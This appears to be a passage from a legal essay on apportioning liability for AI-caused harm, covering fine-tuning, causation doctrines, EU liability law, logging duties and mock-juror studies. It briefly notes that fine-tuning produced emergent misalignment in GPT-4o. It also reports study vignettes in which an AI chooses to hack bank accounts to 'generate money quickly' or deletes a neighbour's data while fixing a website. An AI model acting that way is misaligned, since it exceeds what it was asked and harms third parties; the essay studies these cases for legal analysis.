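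But compute is a poor measure of how much a fine-tune contributes to a harm. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples was enough to produce emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Compute is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of data, and fine-tuning doesn't change the model's size. If the examples averaged 500 tokens (words or parts of words) and the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the fine-tune would have used about one five-millionth of the original compute. To reach one-third, the fine-tuner would need about 10 billion examples.

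The same mismatch appears with useful abilities. Williams and colleagues cite a review in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The review also covered other methods, and most of the techniques in it improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

A large modification can also be beneficial. Hacker and Holweg note that later stages of training may have used 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1. At that share, a separate company doing the later training would have used two-thirds as much compute as the earlier stages and crossed the threshold, even if all of its training made the model safer.

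The Commission calls its threshold indicative, acknowledges that few modifications currently meet it, and may change its approach. The threshold is a defensible way to decide who must file documents, but a court would be seriously mistaken to infer that a fine-tune below it made little difference to an injury.

Responding to an earlier version of the proposal, Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping the compute threshold but adding "consequence scanning", a structured review of what a modification might cause. If the review found a major risk, the modifier would become a provider, however little compute it had used. The review could also cover system prompts and document search, which may need no training. In the dosing case, such a review should have led the fine-tuner to ask which warnings shorter answers would omit. But a company has little incentive to find risks that would give it new duties.

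To decide who is liable for damages, Hacker and Holweg would compare the original and modified models. If only the modified model produces the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, the modifier alone is liable. If the original model does too, its developer can be liable. If both companies contributed, they may be jointly and severally liable.

This test would be unreliable for the dosing error because the result would depend on the number of runs. Suppose the base model behaves as it does with a careful fine-tune, so that the other three faults produce a 4% risk. An expert would expect two harmful results in 50 runs, which is too few to establish a problem, and the developer would escape liability. In 500 runs, the expert would expect 20, and the developer could be liable. Testing the original model alone would also miss the interaction between the two companies' faults.

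### Proposals for fine-tuners

In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, Leyi Zhang (2026) argues that fine-tuning is "capability reconfiguration" rather than ordinary use of a model, because it changes the limits of the model's behaviour, its risks and its suitability for particular uses. Zhang would assign liability according to the ability to control these changes, and fine-tuners would owe a duty of care throughout the fine-tuning lifecycle. Zhang also proposes separate liability rules for data, an objective test of whether new capabilities were foreseeable, and duties to disclose risks and keep records.

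Under the objective test, the court would ask what a competent fine-tuner should have expected, so the fine-tuner in the dosing case would not escape liability just because it had only wanted shorter answers. The records would also help the patient's expert reconstruct the training. But the same data can misalign one base model much more than another, as it did with Llama and Gemma, and a fine-tuner might not be able to predict the difference without information from the developer.

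Hilbert bases responsibility on the intentions behind each layer. The more specifically a party intended the output, the greater its responsibility, and a party that did not intend the output is judged by what it knew or should have known. If someone strips the guardrails from a model accessed through its developer's service, Hilbert would shift some liability from the developer to the deployer or user, but would keep the developer liable if its safeguards were inadequate. Reducing the developer's liability seems easier to justify for an open-weight model, because a developer that hosts its model can still detect the change and stop it.

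The two approaches could differ over an accidental side effect. Zhang's emphasis on control would give the fine-tuner a large role even if it never intended to remove the pharmacist advice. Under Hilbert's approach, its responsibility would depend mainly on whether it should have expected the advice to disappear. The component-supplier analogy can account for both control and foreseeability, but neither has a fixed weight, so companies would find it harder to predict the result.

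Williams and colleagues focus mainly on preventing harm through regulation. They consider placing duties directly on downstream developers, requiring the original developers to reduce the risks of modification, or relying on voluntary guidance and clearer tort law. They recommend guidance for both groups and expect duties on the original developers to be necessary. They would regulate downstream developers directly only if modifications could still create unacceptable risk and the duties would meaningfully reduce that risk.

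Williams and colleagues are cautious partly for practical reasons. When they wrote, Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, made by developers ranging from individuals to multinational corporations. They also found few verifiable cases in which a downstream developer had caused concrete harm, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification was responsible. If so, the threat of damages will do little to make fine-tuners careful.

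A developer that hosts its model could test every customer's fine-tune on a fixed set of medical questions before anyone can use it. Such a test would probably have revealed that the pharmacist advice was missing, whichever company was legally responsible for the omission. A developer cannot require this test once it has published a model's weights, so the case for regulating fine-tuners directly is strongest for open-weight models.

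## When the evidence cannot show whose act did the harm

In the dosing case, the patient knew which system had given the dangerous dose, but sometimes nobody knows which system caused the harm. Suppose an app answers health questions by sending each to one of three models, all from different developers. One answer injures a patient, who loses $100,000, and the app's operator has lost the log that would show which model wrote the answer. One developer's model wrote it, and the other two developers played no part in the injury.

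In the dosing case, a party with a 30% share certainly helped to cause the injury and has to bear part of it. Here, 30% is the chance that a company supplied the model that wrote the harmful answer, and if it didn't, it played no part in the injury. Over 100 such injuries, the party with a 30% share contributed to all of them and the company with a 30% chance to about 30. Charging $30,000 per injury would cost each of them $3 million.

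The difference between a 30% share in causing an injury and a 30% chance of having caused it matters most when another company is insolvent. If a court makes the solvent company cover the insolvent one's part, a company with a 30% share is still paying for an injury it helped to cause, whereas a company with a 30% chance probably did not cause the injury.

### The ordinary rule

In a civil case the plaintiff normally has to prove that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. The plaintiff recovers full damages at a probability of 51% and nothing at 49%. If the probability is 60% in each of 100 similar cases against the same defendant, the defendant pays for all 100 injuries, though it caused only about 60. If the probability is 40% in each, it pays for none, though it caused about 40.

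This produces less total error in individual awards than payment by probability does. If the probability is 60% in each of 100 cases, full payment overcharges the defendant by $100,000 in 40 of them, a total error of $4 million. Paying $60,000 in every case would make the defendant's total bill correct, but it would underpay 60 victims by $40,000 each and overpay the other 40 by $60,000 each, a total error of $4.8 million.

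The ordinary rule works badly when there are several suspects. If each of three developers is less than 50% likely to have supplied the model, the patient loses against all three, even though one of them certainly supplied it. A probability above 50% may also be too little if it rests on statistics alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), an unidentified bus forced a driver to swerve into a parked car on a street where only one company was licensed to run buses. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the odds alone did not prove whose bus it was.

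### Two hunters, one pellet

Courts have made a few exceptions. The California Supreme Court's unanimous decision in *Summers v. Tice* (1948) concerned three men hunting quail. Two of them fired at a bird in the direction of the third, who was 75 yards away in plain view. One pellet hit him in the eye and another in the lip. Most of the damages were for the eye injury, and the pellet that caused it came from only one of the two guns.

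Each hunter was 50% likely to have fired it, just short of what the ordinary rule requires. The court shifted the burden of proof, so each hunter had to show that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, and each was liable for the whole loss. Lawyers call this alternative liability. Carter reasoned that both men had been negligent towards the victim, that both would otherwise escape liability, and that defendants are usually in a far better position to say which of them caused the injury. The last reason was weak on the facts, since two men firing at the same moment may know no more than the victim.

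The rule requires that everyone who may have caused the harm was at fault, and normally that all of them are in court. The patient could sue all three developers but might not be able to show that all three were careless. A developer whose model rarely gives harmful answers may have taken every reasonable precaution, and *Summers* gives no reason to make a developer who was not at fault prove whose model caused the harm.

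### Identical pills from 200 companies

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), from the same court, involved far more parties who might have caused the harm. Judith Sindell developed cancer as a young woman and alleged that diethylstilbestrol (DES), a drug her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage, had caused it. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and after so many years she could not tell whose pills her mother had taken. The court would not apply *Summers*, because the few companies she had sued might not include the one that made those pills.

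It created market-share liability instead, by four votes to three. If the plaintiff sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug, each pays a percentage of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it did not make the pills that caused the injury. Over thousands of cases, each company should pay for roughly as much injury as it caused, regardless of which victims its pills harmed.

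New York's highest court took this reasoning further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). It divided liability by share of the national market, and only a company that had not sold DES for use in pregnancy could avoid paying. A company could not escape liability by proving that a particular plaintiff's mother had taken someone else's pills, because the court based liability on the risk each company had created for the public as a whole. Liability was several, meaning each company paid only its own share, so plaintiffs could not recover their full damages if some of the makers no longer existed.

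American courts have mostly refused to extend market-share liability beyond DES. They have rejected it for asbestos, handguns and lead paint, usually because the products were not interchangeable. In a 1997 Pennsylvania case, the paints contained different lead compounds in different amounts, so some were more toxic than others.

### Increased risk

English law made its own exception for workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. More exposure makes the disease more likely but not more severe, and when several employers have exposed the same worker, doctors cannot determine whose asbestos caused it. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that an employer was liable if it had negligently and materially increased the worker's risk.

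*Fairchild* did not settle how much each employer owed. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), a man had worked with asbestos for two employers, one of which had since become insolvent, and also while self-employed. The Lords held that each employer owed damages only in proportion to the risk it had created. If a worker's loss was $100,000 and his only solvent employer had created 30% of the risk, he would have received $30,000.

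Parliament reversed that result within three months. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, each responsible employer is liable for the whole loss and can seek contribution from the others, so the same worker would receive $100,000. The Act covers only mesothelioma, so the Court of Appeal still followed *Barker* in *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), a lung cancer case. The six employers the family had sued together paid 35.2% of the damages, which matched their share of the man's asbestos exposure.

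The exception also requires the possible causes to work in much the same way. The Lords had earlier refused to presume causation in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), where a premature baby might have lost his sight because a hospital gave him too much oxygen or because of any of four other conditions. *Fairchild* also does not fit the three models easily, because every employer had exposed the worker to asbestos, while only one model answered the patient's question.

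### Loss of a chance

Sometimes the careless party is known, but the victim might well have suffered the same harm anyway. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor failed to diagnose a man's stomach cancer until it was too late. The jury found that he would have had a 37.5% chance of survival with proper care. On the ordinary rule his family would have recovered nothing for his death, since he would probably have died in any case. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court treated the lost chance as an injury in its own right, and valued it as follows:

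damages = full value of the harm × (chance before the negligence − chance after it)

The jury had put the full value at $875,000, so the family received $328,125 for the lost chance. The court limited this rule to medical malpractice.

In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords had refused to award damages for a reduced chance of survival. A doctor had told a man that a lump under his arm was harmless, and the delay in treating his cancer cut his chance of surviving for ten years from 42% to 25%. He would have received 17% of full damages under the Massachusetts formula, but the Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two. Baroness Hale, in the majority, pointed out that if patients with weak cases could recover part of their loss, doctors would expect to pay only part of the loss in stronger cases. A patient who proved causation to 60% would then receive 60% of the damages instead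 of all of them.

If a chatbot had given the same false reassurance, an English patient would face the same obstacle, and a patient in Massachusetts would first have to persuade a court that a rule for doctors also covers software companies.

### Three models and a missing log

The app sends 50% of its questions to model A, 30% to model B and 20% to model C. Market-share liability would therefore charge the three developers $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000. But suppose tests show that the models give harmful answers at different rates:

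| Model | Share of questions | Rate of harmful answers | Harmful answers per 100,000 questions | Chance that it wrote this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% | 500 | 23.8% |
| B | 30% | 2% | 600 | 28.6% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 1,000 | 47.6% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which combines how often the app used each model with how often that model goes wrong:

chance for one model = (its share × its rate) / (the sum of share × rate for all three)

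For model C this is 0.010/0.021, or 47.6%. It handled the fewest questions and is the likeliest culprit.

If all three rates were the same, they would cancel out of the formula and leave only the shares. This is why market share suited DES. The pills shared one chemical formula, so a company that sold 20% of them probably caused about 20% of the injuries. AI models, by contrast, differ in training, safeguards and error rates, and they can change from one version to the next.

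Dividing damages by market share anyway would weaken a developer's incentive to fix a bad model. Suppose each harmful answer causes a $100,000 loss. Over 100,000 questions, C's developer would pay $42 million for the $100 million of harm its model caused, while A's developer would pay $105 million for $50 million of harm. If C's developer cut its error rate from 5% to 1%, it would prevent 800 injuries worth $80 million but pay only $16 million less. If each developer instead paid according to the probability that its model caused the harm, C's developer would save the full $80 million.

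The ordinary rule does even worse. None of the three probabilities reaches 50%, so no developer pays anything. If C's error rate were 6% instead of 5%, its probability would be 52.2%, and it could owe damages for every injury, including those the other models caused.

The Bayes figures depend on the accuracy of the rates used to calculate them, and a general rate of harmful answers is a poor guide to one question on kidney disease. If the patient kept a copy of the conversation, an expert could put the same question to each model 100 times. Suppose A gives the dangerous dose 10 times, B 40 times and C 20 times. The probabilities become 23.8%, 57.1% and 19.0%, so B is now more likely than not to be responsible, though it previously seemed much less likely than C. The shares can also mislead if the app sends most medical questions to A, because A's 50% share of all questions then understates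 its share of medical ones.

### For and against paying by probability

The best argument for probability-based liability is that it makes companies pay for the harm they cause when the same uncertainty recurs across cases. A company that is 40% likely to be responsible in every case never pays under the ordinary rule, however many people it injures. Probability-based liability also removes the 50% threshold, where a small dispute about an error rate can decide whether a company owes everything or nothing.

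However, the company pays people it did not injure and underpays the people it did. That is harder to defend in a single lawsuit than over thousands of claims, because no later case can balance out the errors. The rule could also encourage lawsuits over very small probabilities. A 2% chance of having caused a $100,000 loss is worth $2,000, which might not cover the cost of one expert's tests.

Dividing liability this way can also give companies a reason to hide evidence. Suppose A's developer has private records proving that its model wrote the harmful answer. If the developer keeps them hidden, it pays $23,800 instead of $100,000. Under *Hymowitz*, a company also has no incentive to disclose evidence of its innocence, because it gains nothing by proving it. Any system of this kind therefore needs a penalty for withholding evidence.

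Probability-based liability seems reasonable in the three-model case if all three developers were at fault, the patient is not to blame for the missing log, and the error rates come from tests on similar questions. Those conditions would exclude many cases. Where someone could easily have kept a log, having it would be better than relying on probabilities.

A compensation fund could pay the patient even if no one can tell which model caused the harm. Hilbert describes an American fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on every dose. About 60% of its awards come through settlements that make no finding on causation. A flat levy on every AI answer could work similarly, but it would repeat the flaw in dividing liability by market share, since A's developer would pay the most even though its model is the safest. To avoid this, the levy would have to rise with each model's error rate.

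### Who holds the evidence

The evidence often exists, but the companies hold nearly all of it, including the weights, training records and logs. The patient may have only a copy of the chat, and on some apps the operator can delete even that.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is meant to correct this imbalance. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date brought forward by one day in a correction published in May 2026. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile records into an understandable form as well as hand over existing files. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. For example,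 a judge might let an independent expert test a model on the developer's premises without giving anyone a copy of the weights.

Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a claimant cannot use it to obtain a deleted log. The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a patient who sues only the app's operator may not be able to use Article 9 to obtain records from the three developers.

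Article 10 sets out the presumptions that ease the claimant's burden of proof. A court must presume that a product is defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

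If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. When technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that the defect, or the causal link, is likely. According to the Directive's preamble, a claimant can show this difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

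The presumptions do not help the patient single out one of the three models. A wrong dose is the typical result of a defect in any of them, so the patient could argue for a presumption against each developer. Each developer could reply that another model probably wrote the answer, and a 23.8% chance is hard to call likely. The Directive does not say what percentage counts as likely, so it is unclear whether the 47.6% chance that C wrote the answer would be enough.

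However, the patient may not need to choose. If the operator sells the app under its own name, it is the manufacturer of the finished product and is liable for damage caused by a defective component it built in. It would have to compensate the patient whichever model was defective, provided the patient could show that the harmful answer came from a defect. The operator would then have to work out which developer to pursue without the lost log. This seems fair, since the operator chose the models and was the only party that could have recorded which one answered.

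National courts may apply these rules differently. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had put the Directive into national law, though twelve others had draft laws. Finland and Sweden had proposed less demanding versions of the "excessive difficulties" test. The Directive does not expressly allow countries to vary that test, so the courts may have to decide whether those versions are lawful.

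### Logging duties in the AI Act

A presumption makes up for missing evidence, but the AI Act also tries to make sure that some of the evidence exists. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months. Deployers have a similar six-month duty, as BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* notes.

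Providers must keep logs for at least six months, but the Product Liability Directive gives victims three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. A provider that kept logs only for the minimum period could delete the record of a harmful answer in the seventh month, before the patient linked the injury to the app. The patient could argue that a health app's purpose requires a longer period, but the Act does not specify one, and winning that argument would not restore the log.

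The duties also will not start before December 2027, and a general health app may not count as high-risk. The Act does not specify in detail what most logs should contain. Technical standards could fill that gap, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards had appeared by then, a standard on quality management.

Even so, the logging duty could help a patient who sues over an injury. The Directive's preamble gives a missing logging function as an example of a breach that leads a court to presume a defect. If the law required the app to log its answers and the app could not do so, the operator would have to rebut that presumption. The example concerns a product that cannot keep logs, so it is less clear what follows if the app kept a log and the operator lost it.

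### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive covers claims against manufacturers and certain other businesses in the supply chain. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, in some cases before the victim sued anyone. It would also have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. To benefit from that presumption, the claimant would have had to prove the fault, show that it had probably influenced the output, and prove that the output led to the damage.

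The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. When members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela replied that national governments had been reluctant and that no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He also pointed out that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered parts of the problem.

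That is largely true for a patient suing the maker of a defective chatbot, since the disclosure duty and the presumptions in the Product Liability Directive remain. The loss is greater for a patient suing a clinic that used the chatbot, because that claim depends on national negligence law and no EU presumption links the clinic's carelessness to the chatbot's answer. The Directive also doesn't help someone whose AI agent made a bad investment, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

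The AI Act does not fill this gap. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate it for the Parliament, told Tech Policy Press that its fines can punish a company without compensating the victim. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the centre-right member Arba Kokalari's argument that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Kokalari may be right that companies have enough duties, but a duty owed to a regulator does not help a victim prove who caused an injury.

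A 2025 Mozilla report by the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila recommends something close to the withdrawn proposal. Companies along the chain would share liability if a claimant could show fault. Courts would ease or shift the burden of proof and improve access to evidence, and some cases would call for stricter liability. Hilbert also regards a rebuttable presumption as the usual remedy when a system is too opaque for the victim to prove what went wrong.

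### Presumptions or records

A court can use a presumption to decide who loses a case when the evidence is gone, but the presumption doesn't establish what happened. If a court presumed that each of the three models had caused the injury, none of the developers could use the app's log to rebut the presumption, because they never had the log. Two of them would pay for an injury they did not cause because of someone else's record-keeping mistake.

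A provenance record shows which component produced each output, so it would settle the question. For the app, it could be one line per answer giving the model's name, its version and the time. At 100 bytes a line, records for 100,000 answers would take up only 10 megabytes. If the record showed that model C had written the answer, its developer's 47.6% would rise to 100%, and the other two developers could leave the case.

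Records have limits too. The company that keeps them may be a defendant with a reason to alter them, so they are more convincing if each developer keeps a matching copy. Storing full conversations about health for years also puts users' privacy at risk. And a record of which model answered does not show why it answered badly. If one company had built model C and another had fine-tuned it, the patient would still need the comparisons and reruns described earlier. Tracing the answer to particular training data would be even less reliable.

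The two remedies work best together, with the presumption applied against whoever should have kept the record. American federal courts have a limited version of this. If a party loses electronic evidence that it should have preserved for a lawsuit, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party, but only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. This rule would not cover an operator that was merely careless with its logs. Under a stricter rule, an operator that could not show which model had answered would be liable for the patient's whole loss and would have to seek contribution from the developers. The operator could avoid that risk by keeping 10 megabytes of records.

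## How mock jurors divide blame

Good records can show which model gave an answer and what each party had changed, but they don't divide the fault. In American injury trials, a jury usually turns the evidence into percentages of fault, and the judge then applies the state's liability rule to those figures. If jurors in the dosing case moved 10 points of fault from the clinic to a caregiver who could not pay, the patient would lose $10,000 under several liability.

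Jurors can assign fault only to people and companies, so a juror who mainly blames the chatbot has to shift that blame to a person or company. Verdicts do not show how often this happens.

### Fault assigned to the AI system

Nguyen and colleagues tested it in an experiment published in November 2026. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website for research participants, and taught them a simplified legal test of fault that combined carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeability. Each participant then judged two of four invented cases, all with a loss of $100,000:

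- **Fake kidnapping:** a fan clones an influencer's voice and posts the recordings, and a scammer uses one to extract a ransom from the influencer's husband.
- **Weight-loss plan:** a man gives a friend an AI-written diet and adds his own advice to fast. The friend ignores the AI's warning about kidney conditions and ends up in hospital.
- **Leaked manuscript:** an editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which trains on it and later reproduces long excerpts for strangers.
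- **Data loss:** a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from their shared server.

Participants in the experiment divided the fault three times. They first divided it among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI, and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system cannot legally bear fault, and divided it again among the other three. Finally, they learned how liability rules would turn their percentages into money, and divided it once more.

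Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both cases, 69 (36.3%) gave the AI system some fault at least once. Participants assigned it fault in about 40% of answers on the leaked manuscript and 37% on the data loss, the two cases where the AI had helped to cause the harm, but in only 16% and 10% of answers on the other two cases. The fault they gave the AI was at most weakly correlated with how far they thought AI systems could plan or feel.

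### Where the AI's share goes

We can't say that blame moved from the AI to a person without a baseline for where it should have gone. Three participants first divided blame for the manuscript in the same way, giving 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI.

For their absolute measure, Nguyen and colleagues assume that the company should take over the AI's whole 15%, which gives a baseline of 10, 55 and 35. The law often treats employers this way. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

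The proportional measure removes the AI's share and scales up the others until they total 100, much as some states reallocate an insolvent party's share. Dividing each remaining share by 0.85 gives 11.8, 47.1 and 41.2.

The three participants' second answers would have had very different consequences for the author:

| Author / company / editor | Blame shifted to author or editor? | Author recovers if both others pay | Author recovers under several liability if the editor cannot pay |
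|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | No | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | By the absolute measure only | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | By both measures | $75,000 | $30,000 |

A record is one participant's answers on one case. By the absolute measure, blame shifted to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 records in which the AI had received some fault. It shifted to the victim alone in 23, the user alone in 31 and both in 17. By the proportional measure, blame shifted in 26 of 95 records. That total excludes two in which the AI had received all the fault, because they left nothing to rescale.

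The count of 71 is striking, but it depends on the view that the company should absorb everything, which Nguyen and colleagues do not fully endorse. A juror who raises everyone's blame in proportion has not become harsher on the victim relative to the company. The count of 26 is better evidence of a real change in relative blame, and it is less than 7% of the 389 valid records. Some of those participants may simply have changed their minds about the case, since a rise of just over one percentage point could count as a shift.

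### Ranking parties and setting their shares

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how predictable the percentages were. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, intended it, had an obligation to prevent it and could have prevented it. Among parties that had caused harm unintentionally, those with both an obligation and the ability to prevent it ranked highest, and those with neither ranked lowest.

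In the second phase, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault in 84.0% of pairs, compared with 57.6% when the researchers randomly shuffled each participant's percentages. But parties with identical answers received shares within 10 percentage points of each other in only 37.3% of pairs, not far above the 26.9% after shuffling.

A lawyer could therefore predict which party a juror will blame more, but not by how much. In the dosing case, jurors might well decide that the fine-tuner and the clinic each could and should have prevented the overdose. They would then probably assign each at least as much fault as a caregiver who had no clear duty to know about kidneys and drugs. But one jury might assign 40% to the fine-tuner and 25% to the clinic, and another might do the reverse, which would change what each company owes by $15,000.

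The experiment cannot show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer, because in each of the four cases one company had both developed and deployed the AI.

### Do jurors adjust fault to fit the liability rule?

In the third phase, about two-thirds of the participants learned a rule with a threshold, such as contributory negligence, and the rest learned rules without one. A calculator showed everyone what their percentages would mean in dollars. Participants who wanted to help a victim could therefore see which number to change.

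Fault crossed the relevant threshold in only 10 of 258 records from mock jurors who had learned a threshold rule, and in 3 of 131 from the comparison group. Taken together, the threshold rules made a final answer on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own, but the test of contributory negligence was weak because fewer than a quarter of the records started near enough to its threshold.

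The participants who crossed a threshold did not mention the compensation. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the compensation, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the company's fault for the leaked manuscript from 10% to 51%, assuming that the company had led the editor to think the file would be safe, although nothing in the case indicated this.

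Nguyen and colleagues use these results to support their proposed joint-and-several exception for generative AI. They argue that jurors would rarely invent fault to make a rich company pay. For the participant who answered 25, 30 and 45, the exception would let the author collect $75,000 from the company even if the editor had no money. But it would not restore the $15,000 the author lost when their own share rose from 10% to 25%. The exception also would not help victims in the 23 records where blame moved to the victim alone.

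### Who seems to have caused a bank hack

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied how people choose among causes. In five studies with roughly 700 people from Britain and the United States, participants read that an AI system had hacked hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user. They rated each party's causal role separately from 0 to 100, and the ratings did not have to add up to 100.

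In the first study, the user had asked only for the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI chose hacking as the method. The 50 participants gave the AI an average of 80 and the user 42, an effect size of 0.78 (the gap divided by a standard deviation, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large). The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI had decided for itself:

| What the AI decided | User's causal rating | AI's causal rating | Effect size |
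|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor method, because the user ordered the hack | 82.0 | 62.2 | 0.52 |
| The method | 50.9 | 79.5 | 0.69 |
| Both the goal and the method | 48.0 | 78.1 | 0.58 |

Letting the AI choose the method reversed the ranking. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference, so people seem to have cared mainly about who decided to do something illegal.

The third study, with 160 people, swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a man carried out the hack. People rated a human as more causal than an AI for every one of the same acts:

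| Act | Rating if a human did it | Rating if an AI did it | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering the hack | 82.0 | 56.3 | 0.88 |
| Carrying out an ordered hack | 84.4 | 62.2 | 0.88 |
| Asking only for money | 50.9 | 27.4 | 0.77 |
| Choosing to hack and doing it | 92.7 | 79.5 | 0.73 |

Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see humans as freer than AIs. A man who obeys an order to rob a bank could have refused, so his obedience suggests that he shared the aim, whereas an AI following the same order seems to have had less choice. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how much control participants thought each party had. Participants also were not randomly assigned to read about a human or an AI. The two groups came from separate studies and had average ages of 38 and 45.

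The fourth study, with 159 people in the final analysis, added the AI's developer. In one version, the user ordered the hack, and the developer had released the AI after its own tests showed that the AI could plan attacks on banks. The causal ratings were 85.7 for the user, 77.9 for the developer and 54.3 for the AI. In the other version, the AI chose the method, and the developer had skipped adequate testing. The ratings were then 81.8 for the developer, 73.3 for the AI and 38.1 for the user. The difference between the developer and the user had an effect size of 1.53, but the difference between the developer and the AI was not statistically significant.

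Distance from the harm therefore did little to lower the developer's rating. But the developer had done something plainly wrong in both versions, so the result does not show how people would treat a careful developer. In the version where the AI chose the method, the user's rating was about 13 points lower than in the earlier study without a developer, while the AI's rating did not change significantly.

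The last study divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI chose to hack, participants rated the tool at 78.4 and the model at 68.7, a small effect of 0.34. When the user ordered the hack, the ratings did not differ significantly. Jurors might see a deployer's tools as more of a cause than a developer's model, although the story did not assign the two parts to different companies.

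Splitting the AI in two also cut the user's rating to 25.0, from 50.9 for the same request to a single AI system. Shapley values also depend on how many parties we count, but that follows from the formula. In this study people rated each party separately, and the description alone seems to have changed their view of the user. A user's lawyer would have good reason to describe the AI as many components, and the company's lawyer would have good reason to call it one product.

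People in both experiments were willing to hold an AI system responsible, but far more so in Carro and Lagnado's. One likely reason is that Nguyen and colleagues first taught participants that fault requires carelessness. If so, a judge's instructions could substantially reduce how much jurors blame the machine. In both experiments, people also considered what each party should have done, as well as how close it was to the harm.

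### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) gives a different explanation for why people get blamed when machines fail. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they reacted wrongly amid confusing alarms. News reports emphasised the pilots' mistakes. A typical report didn't mention until its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

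People in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment blamed the AI first and shifted the blame when they had to, whereas in Elish's account people think from the start that the machine worked as designed and the human was at fault. Elish's crumple zone also concerns operators, so it does not explain why some participants shifted blame to the author of the leaked manuscript, who had not used the AI.

An experiment on partly automated cars supports Elish's argument. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) told 250 people about a car that suddenly signalled its driver to take over and then crashed. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but did not blame them any less. They rated the manufacturer's responsibility about 56 points lower than the driver's on a 100-point scale.

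Carro and Lagnado's fourth study had a result in the opposite direction. The developer expected users to supervise the AI continuously, but the user left it running while he went grocery shopping, and the AI chose to hack while he was away. He was in much the same position as an inattentive driver, yet participants rated him as far less causal than the developer.

The results may differ because Carro and Lagnado told participants that the developer had skipped its safety tests, whereas Beckers and colleagues varied only what the driver was doing. Even in the car experiment, participants who mentioned the manufacturer's shortcomings blamed it more and the driver less.

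Elish's own counterexample fits this explanation. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer instead of the technicians.

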